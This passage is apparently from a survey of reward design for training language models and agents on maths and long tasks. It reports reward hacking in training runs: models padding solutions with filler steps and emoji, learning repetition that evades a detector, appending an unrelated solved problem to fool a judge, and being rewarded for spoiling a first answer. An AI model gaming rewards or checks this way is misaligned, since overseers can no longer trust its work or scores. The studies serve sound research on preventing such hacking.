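Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Before this training, the model solved 24.9 percent of the problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.6 percent, but adding the raw step scores to the reward lowered it to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training data. Solutions became longer and contained many more steps, until some steps were just a single word or an emoji.

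One of the printed solutions is for a question about the tenth term of a sequence. It opens with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Later steps include "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The scores summed to a return of 146.42. The PRM gave the late filler low scores, but each filler step still added a little to the sum, and the model could write any number of them.

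The high scores for the opening steps probably come from how the PRM was trained. Another model continued each partial solution eight times, and the label was "correct" if any continuation reached the right answer. A step that does nothing leaves a solvable problem solvable, so this rule labels it correct.

Simple corrections for length did not remove the problem. Gao and colleagues padded real solutions and compared the returns. A constant penalty per step still gave higher returns to solutions with nonsense steps at the end or a repeated step in the middle. Dividing the scores by the number of steps handled those cases better, but when the last sentence was repeated enough times, both corrections gave the padded solution a higher return than the original. Standardising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the decline in accuracy. Accuracy fell from 29.7 percent after the second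 pass through the data to 12.4 percent after the fifth.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies, which they call Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for step k = min(score of step k − η, 0).

With η = 0.9, the three useful steps and the ten trivial ones all receive zero reward, so only the final answer can distinguish the two solutions. A filler step that scores 0.12 receives a reward of −0.78. Since no step can receive more than zero, padding never increases the total reward, although a model can avoid penalties by writing fewer steps.

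Delta rewards each step except the last two with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step receives its full score, and the last step receives only the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a solution has four steps, and the first three score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Their rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8. A training algorithm usually credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. Without the reward for a correct answer, these sums are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The later scores cancel, so the return for each step before the last is its own score plus the reward for a correct answer.

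The cancellation resembles the telescoping sum in potential-based shaping, but the subtraction is reversed. Shaping rewards a step with the score after it minus the score before it, so with a fixed final term the scores cannot change which step is best. Delta removes the scores of later steps and keeps the score of the step being credited, so the PRM does affect which step is best.

Delta therefore lacks the shaping theorem's guarantee. A solution's total reward is the score of its first step plus the reward for correctness, and the model chooses that first step. Suppose one approach opens with a step that scores 0.95 and reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time, while another opens with a step that scores 0.5 and succeeds 68 percent of the time. With a weight of 1 on the step score and 5 on correctness, the expected totals are 3.95 and 3.90, so the less reliable approach earns more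 reward on average.

A small incentive to delay also remains. Suppose the model is ready to give its answer but first writes one more trivial step, which scores 0.9. That step's return is 0.9 higher than the answer's would have been, because the last step, which gives the answer, earns no step score. The matching deduction falls on the step before the trivial one, so it doesn't discourage the delay. The solution's total reward is the same either way, so an algorithm that compares only totals would not favor the extra step. Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive, because a clipped score is never positive.

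Both remedies prevented the collapse during training. The table shows the same small model's accuracy on MATH, first when it always picks the most probable next token and then when it samples from its predictions.

| Training reward | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answers + raw step scores (after one pass) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
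| Correct answers + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answers + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correct answers + Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The combination of Clip and Delta improves on raw scores almost entirely by avoiding the collapse. It scored less than one point higher than rewarding only correct answers when the model picked its most probable tokens. Gao and colleagues repeated that comparison on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. On MATH, the combination scored 0.2 to 0.7 points higher for four of them and 0.4 points lower for the fifth.

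### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng and colleagues apply the rule for choosing answers to training. In their method, PURE, the value of a solution is its lowest step score. The worst step and every step before it receive that score as their return, because the earlier steps led to the worst one. Later steps receive zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that gives lower scores more weight and then sums the weighted scores as usual.

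One of their training examples shows how summing the step rewards goes wrong. The model wrote three steps about how to approach a problem, then six steps of solution, several of them incorrect. Although the PRM gave the incorrect steps negative scores, the sums starting at each of the first three steps were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the sum from every later step was negative. Training on these sums would make planning more likely and solving less likely, so a model could learn to plan without solving anything. With PURE's rule, all nine returns were negative, and the first incorrect step had the lowest.

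The rules treat an added trivial step very differently. The table below uses a threshold of 0.9 for Clip and excludes the reward for a correct answer.

| Rule | Three useful steps at 0.95 | The same, plus a trivial step at 0.9 | Ten trivial steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.85 | 3.75 | 9 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta (total) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

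Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems and tested them on five sets of competition mathematics. When the reward was the sum of the reasoning-step scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, even when the reward also included correct answers to some problems. By training step 80, its average accuracy had dropped to around 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. When the reward was the minimum reasoning-step score alone, its accuracy rose to 49.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent when only correct answers were rewarded. Training with the minimum matched the accuracy of training on correct answers in about 30 percent as many training steps.

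A mixture of the two rewards did best, at 53.3 percent. It used step scores for all the problems and checked the final answers to a tenth of them. Much of its lead comes from AMC23, a small test on which one question is worth 2.5 points. The mixture scored 82.5 percent there, while each reward alone scored 60. On the other four tests, it averaged 46.0 percent, compared with 45.3 for rewarding only correct answers. The mixture also beat rewarding only correct answers on the other two models, by 2.7 and 3.8 points, and no single test contributed as much to those leads.

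These scores come from the best version of the model saved during training, so a collapse later in the run does not lower them. When training used the minimum without checking final answers, the step rewards kept rising after training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw such a collapse in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

In another run, the researchers combined a reward for correct final answers with step rewards at double weight, and training collapsed at step 365. A few steps earlier, the model had begun to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker rewarded them, and within five updates the model had learned to repeat itself everywhere. The researchers tried withholding the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned forms of repetition that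 the detector missed. A reward for the final answer does not penalize padding either, so it can reinforce padding that accompanies correct answers.

### Too few steps

Rules that stop extra steps from adding reward can favor solutions with few steps too strongly. Cheng and colleagues describe models that put an entire solution into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of checking step by step. They trace this to an earlier version of their algorithm, which subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts from every step, so a solution with more steps lost more reward. For example, if two solutions each have a total reward of 0.8 and the average is 0.2, a solution with two steps ends up with 0.4 and one with six steps ends up with −0.4. Subtracting a baseline for each token, scaled by the maximum length instead of the number of steps, removed the bias.

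Other models stopped attempting the problems and output only "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step without seeing what comes after it, so it scored a harmless sentence as a good first step. When that sentence was the whole solution, there was no bad step to lower the minimum score. Checking some final answers fixed this, because these responses never contained the correct answer.

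Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several step rewards and saw it write both too many steps and too few. Their PRM writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One reward weighted the verdict at 0.6 and the fraction of steps marked correct at 0.4. With this reward, Qwen learned to split simple operations into tiny steps. A problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with basic additions spread over several lines.

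Averaging leads to padding because easy steps dilute a mistake, even though the ten trivial steps in the table above have a lower average than the three useful ones. If one step in four is wrong, the fraction of correct steps is 0.75, which contributes 0.30 to the reward. If the model divides the correct work into 39 steps and keeps the mistake as one step, the fraction is 39/40, which contributes 0.39.

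Another design, Global Step-Reward, gave each correct step 1/K and each incorrect step −1/K in a solution with K steps, and credited every token with the rewards for its own step and all later steps. The model collapsed its solutions into a single step. Before the algorithm normalises the rewards, tokens in the first step of a flawless five-step solution receive a credit of 1 and those in the last receive 0.2, while all tokens in a flawless one-step solution receive 1. The PRM also tended to mark the first part of a one-step solution as correct, which kept the reward positive.

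A third design, Selective Advantage, uses the verdict on the whole solution but ignores it for steps where the PRM's judgment differs. Incorrect steps get no credit in a good solution, and correct steps get no blame in a bad one. Without a penalty for the number of steps, this design also led to padding, because the PRM found few errors in very long solutions and so had little effect. Selective Advantage still had the highest accuracy of the designs, averaging 44.0 percent on three tests, against 41.1 percent for the verdict alone. Two of the tests have only 30 questions each, so the gap is equivalent to two or three questions.

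### Rewarding progress towards a correct answer

Setlur and colleagues argue that the reward for a step should be the change it makes in the chance of reaching a correct answer. They measure that chance by how often a second model, called the prover, would succeed if it took over from a given point. If the prover succeeds 40 percent of the time before a step and 60 percent after it, the reward is 0.2. If a step makes success less likely, the reward is negative.

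This is a signed difference reward in which the score function Φ is the prover's chance of success. Restating the question earns roughly zero, because the prover is about as likely to solve the problem before the restatement as after it. If the prover solves the problem 80 percent of the time from either point, a level reward would give the restatement 0.8.

Setlur and colleagues observed padding when they trained a model by rewarding each step for the prover's chance of success after it, rather than for the change in that chance. The model began answer after answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", followed by a restatement and some formulas in capital letters. In several runs, training got stuck on this behavior, although correct solutions would have earned more reward. One of the four answers they print is still correct, giving 5n + 10 as the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n.

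Running the prover many times for every step would be slow, so they trained models to predict the change. These models are called process advantage verifiers (PAVs), after the reinforcement learning term "advantage", which means how much better an action is than the average action in the same state. For each model they wanted to improve, they collected over 300,000 partial solutions as training data and sampled 20 continuations from each to estimate its chance of success.

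The reward that guides training is

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a),

where s is the partial solution so far and a is the next step. Q^π is the chance that the model in training, π, will reach a correct answer after the step. A^μ is the change in the chance for the prover, μ, and α sets its weight.

Each step receives credit only for its own change in the prover's chance of success. If it were also credited with the changes made by later steps, those changes would telescope, as in potential-based shaping, and the prover would not affect which step looked best. Crediting only the immediate change lets the prover affect this. The model can therefore receive credit for a good step in a solution that later fails, and it may also learn to favour steps that help the prover more than they help the model.

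### Which prover works best

Using the model in training as the prover adds no information. A correct-answer reward already makes a step more or less likely according to how it changes the model's own chance of success, so the extra term repeats the same signal. Very strong and very weak provers don't help either, because their chance of success barely depends on whether the last step was good or bad. It stays close to 1 for a very strong prover, which can correctly complete almost any partial solution, and close to 0 for a very weak one.

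Setlur and colleagues identify two properties of a useful prover. The change in its chance of success must differ enough between the model's possible next steps to tell them apart, and its ranking of those steps must not conflict too much with how they affect the model's own chance of success. Neither property requires the prover to be stronger than the model.

One way to make a prover is to give the original model several attempts and count it as successful if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. If a good step raises q from 0.1 to 0.2, the prover's chance of success rises by the following amounts.

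| Attempts | Before the step | After the step | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

When PAVs guided a search through possible solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32. In a separate toy problem, a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens and earned a reward only if the whole sequence appeared. Progress rewards made learning about ten times as efficient on this problem, but only when the prover was of intermediate strength.

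In reinforcement learning on mathematics with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7 points over correct-answer rewards alone and reached a given accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for both models, even though they overtook it within a few updates. The models trained with progress rewards also solved some problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts.

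These gains are much larger than those of Gao and colleagues, but the two studies use different models, training algorithms and PRMs. Some of the gap may come from the prover's extra information about which steps are promising rather than from taking differences.

### Do differences beat levels in matched tests?

Gao and colleagues compared the rewards using the same model, data and PRM, and Delta clearly beat the raw sum. Clip also beat it, without rewarding differences. Clip scores each step by its level and prevents the total from growing with length. Delta was 0.4 points ahead of Clip when the model picked its most probable tokens and 0.4 points behind when it sampled. These results favour rewards with a bounded total over raw sums, but they give no reason to prefer differences to levels when the total is bounded. Delta is also a poor stand-in for a progress reward, because it subtracts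 the next score instead of the previous one.

The experiment with restated questions is a closer match, because Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's change with its level and kept the rest of the formula. They describe how the level failed and print examples, but they don't give its accuracy. They note that the two rewards would be equivalent if the algorithm could compare every possible next step from the same partial solution, since the subtraction lowers all their rewards equally. In training, the algorithm sees only a few sampled steps, and a level gives positive credit to almost anything the model writes. The subtraction removes this shared part of the credit and leaves a less noisy signal.

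They did measure the difference for search, where a program extends several partial solutions and keeps the best. A program that ranks solutions only by level may keep a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, because it started from a promising position, and discard one that raised it by 0.20 from a worse position. Adding the prover's change to the level made the search about eight times as compute-efficient. This is good evidence for measuring progress when choosing among solutions, but search does not train the model to exploit the score.

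### Judging whole solutions

Another approach scores the solution as a whole, so extra steps cannot inflate a sum, but a judge may still prefer longer answers. Rahman and colleagues found an extreme case when they rewarded only the PRM's final verdict and did not restrict the format. After failing to solve the given problem, the model added an unrelated problem that it could solve, along with the solution. The PRM judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. Allowing only one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this.

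*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model with access to a reference solution to grade reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. When this grade was the only reward, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems, first rose to 44.0 percent. Then the answers grew longer and earned higher grades without being more accurate. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps, and by the end the model was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

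GRPO amplifies the judge's occasional errors. Suppose all four attempts in a group are wrong, but the judge mistakenly gives one long attempt 0.5 and the others 0. GRPO gives the long attempt an advantage of 1.73, reinforcing it as strongly as if it were the only correct attempt in the group.

Tan and colleagues therefore compare the judge's grades only among attempts with correct answers, so a wrong answer can no longer gain from good grades. They add the resulting advantage for reasoning quality to an advantage for correctness, which they calculate over the whole group. When every attempt is correct, the advantage for correctness is zero, but the model can still learn from the advantage for reasoning.

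With this method, accuracy on OlympiadBench reached 51.3 percent, while training on correct answers alone peaked at 46.3 percent and then declined. Multiplying the judge's grade by the reward for correctness gave 46.7 percent. A control experiment tested whether length explained the improvement by replacing the judge's grade with a signal based on length, again only among correct answers. Accuracy reached 47.0 percent and then fell to 40.5 percent, so length alone did not explain the improvement. The method did produce longer solutions, at around 4,600 tokens. On problems that both models solved, 48 percent of its solutions contained an explicit check of the work, compared with 23 percent after training on correct answers alone.

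## Can long agent tasks be trained on measured progress?

An agent repairing a company's sales database may work for dozens of turns and still fail the final check. If only a pass earns a reward, the training algorithm has little to learn from at first, because nearly every attempt fails. Several research groups therefore also reward partial progress. Their results are mostly encouraging, but they depend heavily on what the progress score measures and which turns get credit.

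### Groups in which every attempt fails

If an agent solves a task with probability p, a GRPO group of G independent attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of solving the task | No success in 8 attempts | No success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |

Under a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from such a group. Trainers can discard these groups and sample new ones, which works well when they are rare. *Tev* points out that on long tasks they are most common at the start of training, when the model is weakest. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, passed only 3.2 percent of the paper's training tasks with one attempt at each. If all the tasks were equally hard, 77 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the share is higher if some tasks are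 harder than others.

The problem is milder when one attempt in the group succeeds, but the other seven all get the same negative advantage, even if one of them completed every stage except the last.

### How Tev scores unfinished work

*Tev* builds each task backwards from its answer. A program first generates a complete and correct dataset, such as the customers, products and transactions of a retail business. It writes the dataset out as ordinary files, then damages them according to a recorded plan, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others. The agent sees only the damaged files and the instructions. Because the program has the correct result of every stage, it can grade unfinished work without a human or a language model as judge.

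The program also produces a graph of the stages and their prerequisites. In the retail task, the agent must load a table of transactions and tables describing customers and products, link them, and calculate summary figures. The links count only if the tables are correct.

After every turn, a grader gives each stage a score between 0 and 1, then caps it at the lowest score among all the stages it depends on. The progress score Φ is the weighted sum of the capped scores. Suppose three stages in a chain have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and their own scores are 1, 0.5 and 1. The third stage depends on the second, so it also counts as 0.5, and Φ is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.65. If the agent then ruins the second stage and its score drops to 0, Φ falls to 0.3. Without the cap, Φ would fall only from 0.8 to 0.6.

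Before accepting a task, the researchers test it with 14 ways of cheating, including handing in nothing, copying the input, producing a correctly formatted file with minimal content, and looking for the hidden answers. Each must get zero on both the progress score and the final check. The two graders share no code with each other or with the reference solutions, so a bug in one does not automatically appear in the others. These precautions are stricter than those in most of the reward designs described so far, but they cover only the tricks the researchers thought of, and a model in training may find others.

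### Why Tev keeps the final score

The reward is 1 for passing, plus 0.25 times the change in Φ at every turn. Since Φ starts at 0, the changes telescope and the total is

R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 Φ(final state).

The per-turn differences therefore add up to an end-state reward, so an agent earns nothing extra by damaging its work and then restoring it. It also can't gain by lowering the starting score, because measurement begins with the untouched files.

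If the researchers set the final potential to zero, as in classical shaping, every failed attempt would again have a total of 0, and groups with only failed attempts would provide no training signal. They therefore keep the final score and accept that doing so changes the objective.

A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so a success always earns more than a failure. But a policy that passes less often can still earn a higher average reward. Suppose one policy passes 10 percent of the time and its failures reach an average Φ of 0.9, while another passes 20 percent of the time and its failures average only 0.1. Their expected rewards are about 0.33 and 0.27, so training would favour the policy that succeeds half as often. *Tev* shows that this can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

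When no attempt in a group succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.25 weight on the progress score, so that score alone determines what GRPO reinforces. A small weight therefore does not limit the harm from a bad score in these groups, which are the ones progress rewards are meant to help. The paper cites work by Wang (2026) in which GRPO-trained agents collapsed because the extra reward did not match the task.

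To check how much information the progress score adds, the researchers ran 24 groups of eight attempts on the retail task, half with the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and half with the trained one. None of the 192 attempts passed, but the progress scores differed within every group. In one group, two attempts submitted an incomplete database and five ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can process. The remaining attempt completed the database but never submitted it, so it earned 0.25 instead of 1.25.

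### Tev's comparison with pass-or-fail reward

The researchers compared reward designs on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. They tested it five times on each of 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark.

| Training reward | Average score | Attempts fully solved | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
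| Pass or fail + level reward | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |
| Pass or fail + signed difference | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |

Training on pass or fail did not help here, while both progress rewards raised the average score. The evidence for preferring signed differences to levels is much weaker. The gap in the last column is two tasks against one, and the level version also credited each turn only with the score immediately after it, so the comparison changes two things at once. The level reward reportedly led to longer attempts, more of which ran out of context before submitting.

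Progress rewards also reduced the compute used per training step, from 16.7 GPU-hours with pass-or-fail rewards to 9.0 with signed differences. This is probably because the system discards and replaces groups with identical rewards, which are more common with pass-or-fail rewards.

After training on all 1,170 tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 28 percent of the benchmark tasks at least once in five attempts, up from 17 percent before training and level with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which it had not trained for, its success rate per attempt rose from 4 to 10 percent. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the new tasks. The stated limits are that all the tasks are synthetic and take place in a computer terminal, and that each new kind of work needs its own generator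 and graders. The researchers also never tuned the weight of 0.25.

### Which turn should get the credit?

Many tasks already come with a list of acceptance checks. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs these checks after every turn instead of only at the end. Its progress score is the fraction of checks passed, and each turn earns half the change in that fraction.

One of their examples is a request to move a wake-up alarm and disable two others. An agent reads the list of alarms, changes the time, disables only one alarm and then wrongly declares the task complete. Its rewards for the four turns are 0, 0.167, 0.167 and 0. Each turn is credited with its own reward plus all later rewards, which gives 0.333, 0.333, 0.167 and 0. Reading the list therefore gets credit for the changes that follow it, while the false declaration gets none.

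The method counts only checks that fail at the start, so the progress score begins at zero. Breaking something that was already right does not lower this score, and only the reward for final success can penalise it. But if the agent undoes its own progress, it loses as much reward as that progress earned.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with three runs per design. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed in the standard test.

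| Training reward | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Success + final progress, shared by all turns | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Success + progress credited to turns | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| The same, with γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

For any given attempt, the second and third designs give the same total. Adding final progress to that total separates failed attempts from each other, but it did not help consistently. Crediting individual turns helped at every model size, and also in a harder test with unfamiliar apps. This suggests that failed groups are only part of the problem on AppWorld, where the untrained 4B model already completed 17.8 percent of the standard test. Failed groups should matter more on tasks as hard as those in *Tev*. Even on AppWorld, 54.9 percent of the failed groups at 4B contained attempts with different amounts of progress.

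The advantage shrinks for larger models. At 35B, another algorithm that rewards only success reached 78.5 percent, almost the same as rewarding turn-level progress. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the larger model having fewer failures left to learn from.

The last row shows that discounting hurt performance by a surprisingly large amount. With γ = 0.95, a success ten turns away counts for 0.60 of its full value and one twenty turns away for 0.36, so early turns get less credit in longer solutions even when every step is necessary. The trained 9B model's attempts were on average 20 percent shorter than those of the model trained only on success, and the losses were mostly in medium and hard tasks.

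When no checks are available, a trained model can estimate progress. *DeltaTTG* (2026) trains a model on recorded attempts to estimate the remaining work, then freezes it. The change in this estimate after each step determines how much of the attempt's outcome advantage that step receives. The outcome still determines the advantage, so if every attempt in a group fails, there is none to distribute.

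### Signed differences against levels

Chen and colleagues, whose loop theorem was discussed earlier, also ran a controlled comparison of progress rewards. Their agents work through a series of images using tools for tasks such as reading text and counting objects. Each image disappears from the model's context when the next one arrives, so the agent has to store what it will need later. For instance, it may have to read the text on several images and then name the one that contained a certain word.

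A graph lists the evidence each task requires, and a piece of evidence counts only if everything it depends on also holds. Strict completion requires every piece, including the right answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, with three different rewards, using the same starting model and training budget for each. Without a progress reward, the model learned only from penalties for errors.

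| Progress reward | Strict completion, 500 episodes | Strict completion, 200 held-out episodes | Subgoals verified, 500 episodes | Subgoals verified, 200 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | 25.8% | 15.5% | 51.8% | 36.3% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% | 54.1% | 33.6% |
| Level | 22.6% | 12.0% | 49.4% | 33.6% |

On the 500 episodes, signed differences led levels by 3.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points. The interval allows for chance in the selection of episodes but not for differences between training runs. The paper gives no interval for the 2-point lead over no progress reward, a difference of ten episodes. On the held-out set, the three models completed 31, 25 and 24 episodes. On the larger set, the model with no progress reward verified the most subgoals, so signed differences helped the model finish tasks rather than collect more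 evidence overall.

A level reward gives the agent credit for the same partial evidence at every step, so it favours holding that evidence over finishing, as in the earlier example of the agent that waits without answering. If answering ends the episode, an agent that answers early also gives up the remaining rewards.

This training method's credit assignment probably makes the problem worse, because it reinforces any action whose own immediate reward is positive. With signed differences, an action that changes nothing gets zero reward and has no effect on training. With a level reward, the same action gets 0.5 if the task is half complete, so the model learns to repeat it. In a task with eight subgoals, the penalty for an error is 1/8. If the level reward kept that penalty, an error in a half-complete task would still get 0.375, and training would make that error more likely.

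A second experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, separated the effect of the reward from the effect of how the algorithm assigns credit. It measured strict completion on 200 episodes.

| Training reward | Same credit for the whole attempt | Credit for individual actions |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| Signed progress and penalties for errors | 54.0% | 60.0% |

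Here, unlike on AppWorld, rewarding progress helped even when all the actions in an attempt shared the credit. One likely reason is that strict completion requires evidence as well as an answer. The progress reward covers both, while the other reward covers only the answer.

### When a judge rewards good working habits

A film edit can't be checked against a complete list of facts. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on four stages of making a movie trailer, from choosing shots to adding sound and transitions. The finished work received an outcome score. In some runs, a language model also judged each turn using the history of the attempt and the tool's response.

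These grades encouraged careful habits, such as looking at the footage and reasoning before acting. The judge did not measure how much the edit had improved, so the grades were closer to an activity reward than to a signed difference. With a fixed weight of 0.5 on the grades, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30 of 50. The agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before submitting anything.

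| Training reward | Overall score | Score on the final stage | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome + process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome + process, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

This differs from the padding problem with summed step scores in mathematics. The researchers compared each grade with the grades at the same turn in other attempts, so an extra turn did not automatically add to the total. But the agents could still earn better grades by looking more diligent at each turn.

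In the best run, the weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and fell to zero by update 30. The agents kept many of the useful habits, and far fewer attempts ran out of budget. But the researchers chose this schedule after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, and another task might need a different schedule.

The fixed weight did not do the same harm in the final stage, adding sound and transitions, where even the fixed process reward beat outcome-only training. The untrained model took an average of 87 turns on this stage, compared with 15 to 22 on the others, and the judge rated 17 percent of those turns good and 36 percent bad. Outcome-only training may have done worse here because it gives every turn the same credit, which is especially crude when an attempt mixes good and bad work. Zhao and colleagues did not test a reward for measured changes in the quality of the edit, so their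 results don't show whether such a reward would have avoided the collapse.

### Learning a progress score from robot recordings

Robots often have to judge progress from camera images alone. A common method trains a model on successful demonstrations and uses elapsed time as the label, so an image halfway through a demonstration gets a score of 0.5. This assumes that progress never stops or reverses. If a robot drops a cup while moving it to a shelf, the model may still predict rising progress and reward the action that caused the drop.

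Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, add comparisons within real recordings. When a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, an annotator marks only that the state after the drop is worse than the states before the drop and after the pickup, and doesn't have to decide whether the dropped cup means 20 or 30 percent progress. If the model scores the states before the drop and after the pickup at 0.60 and 0.55, and the required margin is 0.10, it is penalized for scoring the dropped cup above 0.45. Time labels from successful recordings still set the overall scale.

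The resulting score is the potential in classical shaping, with a final potential of zero. The robots' learning algorithms estimate the value of individual states and actions, so they can benefit from this feedback even though it cancels out over the whole episode.

In 40 simulated tasks, average success was 18 percentage points higher than with a reward only for completing the task. On real robots, success after 30 minutes of training rose from 23.3 to 60.0 percent on three insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, and from 66.7 to 90.0 percent on three object-handling tasks. The best competing learned reward reached 37.8 percent on the insertion tasks and 81.7 percent on the object-handling tasks. The real-robot results come from three training runs per task.

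An ablation on four simulated tasks supports the idea that recognising losses matters. Average success over training was 36.7 percent with time labels and comparisons, but 19.6 percent with time labels alone. Comparisons alone also worked poorly because the model gave almost every image the same score, so the differences were too small to guide the robot.

The combined model was still far from reliable. On recordings in which the robot lost progress and never recovered it, its predictions satisfied 54 percent of the comparisons, up from 42 percent with time labels alone. Such errors can slow learning, but they don't change the optimal policy.

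## Does a reward for self-correction make a model spoil its first answer?

It can, and two research groups have published training runs in which models learned to do so. If correcting a mistake earns more reward than being right the first time, a model can increase its reward by making a mistake on purpose. Researchers introduced such rewards because a model rewarded only for being correct tends to give its best answer first and then repeat it, even when it is wrong.

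### Models that never change their answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that answer each question twice. After the first attempt, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct it, without revealing whether the answer was right. Before self-correction training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH fell from 52.6 percent at the first attempt to 41.4 percent at the second. It changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8 percent of the problems and corrected a wrong answer on only 4.6 percent.

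Rewarding the model for a correct second attempt made both attempts more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow because the model soon learned to keep its first answer most of the time. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to improve its answers or by learning to give the best possible answer first and leave it alone. Only learning to improve answers helps with new problems that the model initially gets wrong.

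Revising can also lower a model's expected score if the model isn't good at it yet. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a picture of a chart. After its first attempt, the model sees the chart its code produced, or an error message, and can revise the code. Before reinforcement learning, its revisions of working code lowered the score by about half a point out of 100 on average, so repeating the code was the better choice. When training rewarded only the final chart, the model repeated its code unchanged in 46.9 percent of cases.

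Training on single answers can produce the same habit. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), when a model trained this way failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times in about 70 percent of cases.

### A bonus that makes mistakes valuable

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, adds a bonus for improvement. Let r₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r₂ be the same for the second answer. The first answer earns r₁. The second earns r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), where α sets the size of the bonus. Together they earn

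(1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

With α = 10, the value used in the experiments, the rewards are as follows.

| First answer, then second | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus is a signed difference, but the model also writes the first answer, which is the starting point. When α is above 1, r₁ has a negative weight in the total, so a wrong first answer raises the total if the second answer will be right anyway. The robot that emptied the bins onto the floor before switching on its log also gained by making its starting point worse.

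A model that answers wrongly at first still has to get the second answer right. Suppose it does so with probability p after a right first answer and q after a wrong one. The expected totals are (1 − α) + (1 + α)p and (1 + α)q, so the wrong first answer earns more whenever

p − q < (α − 1)/(α + 1).

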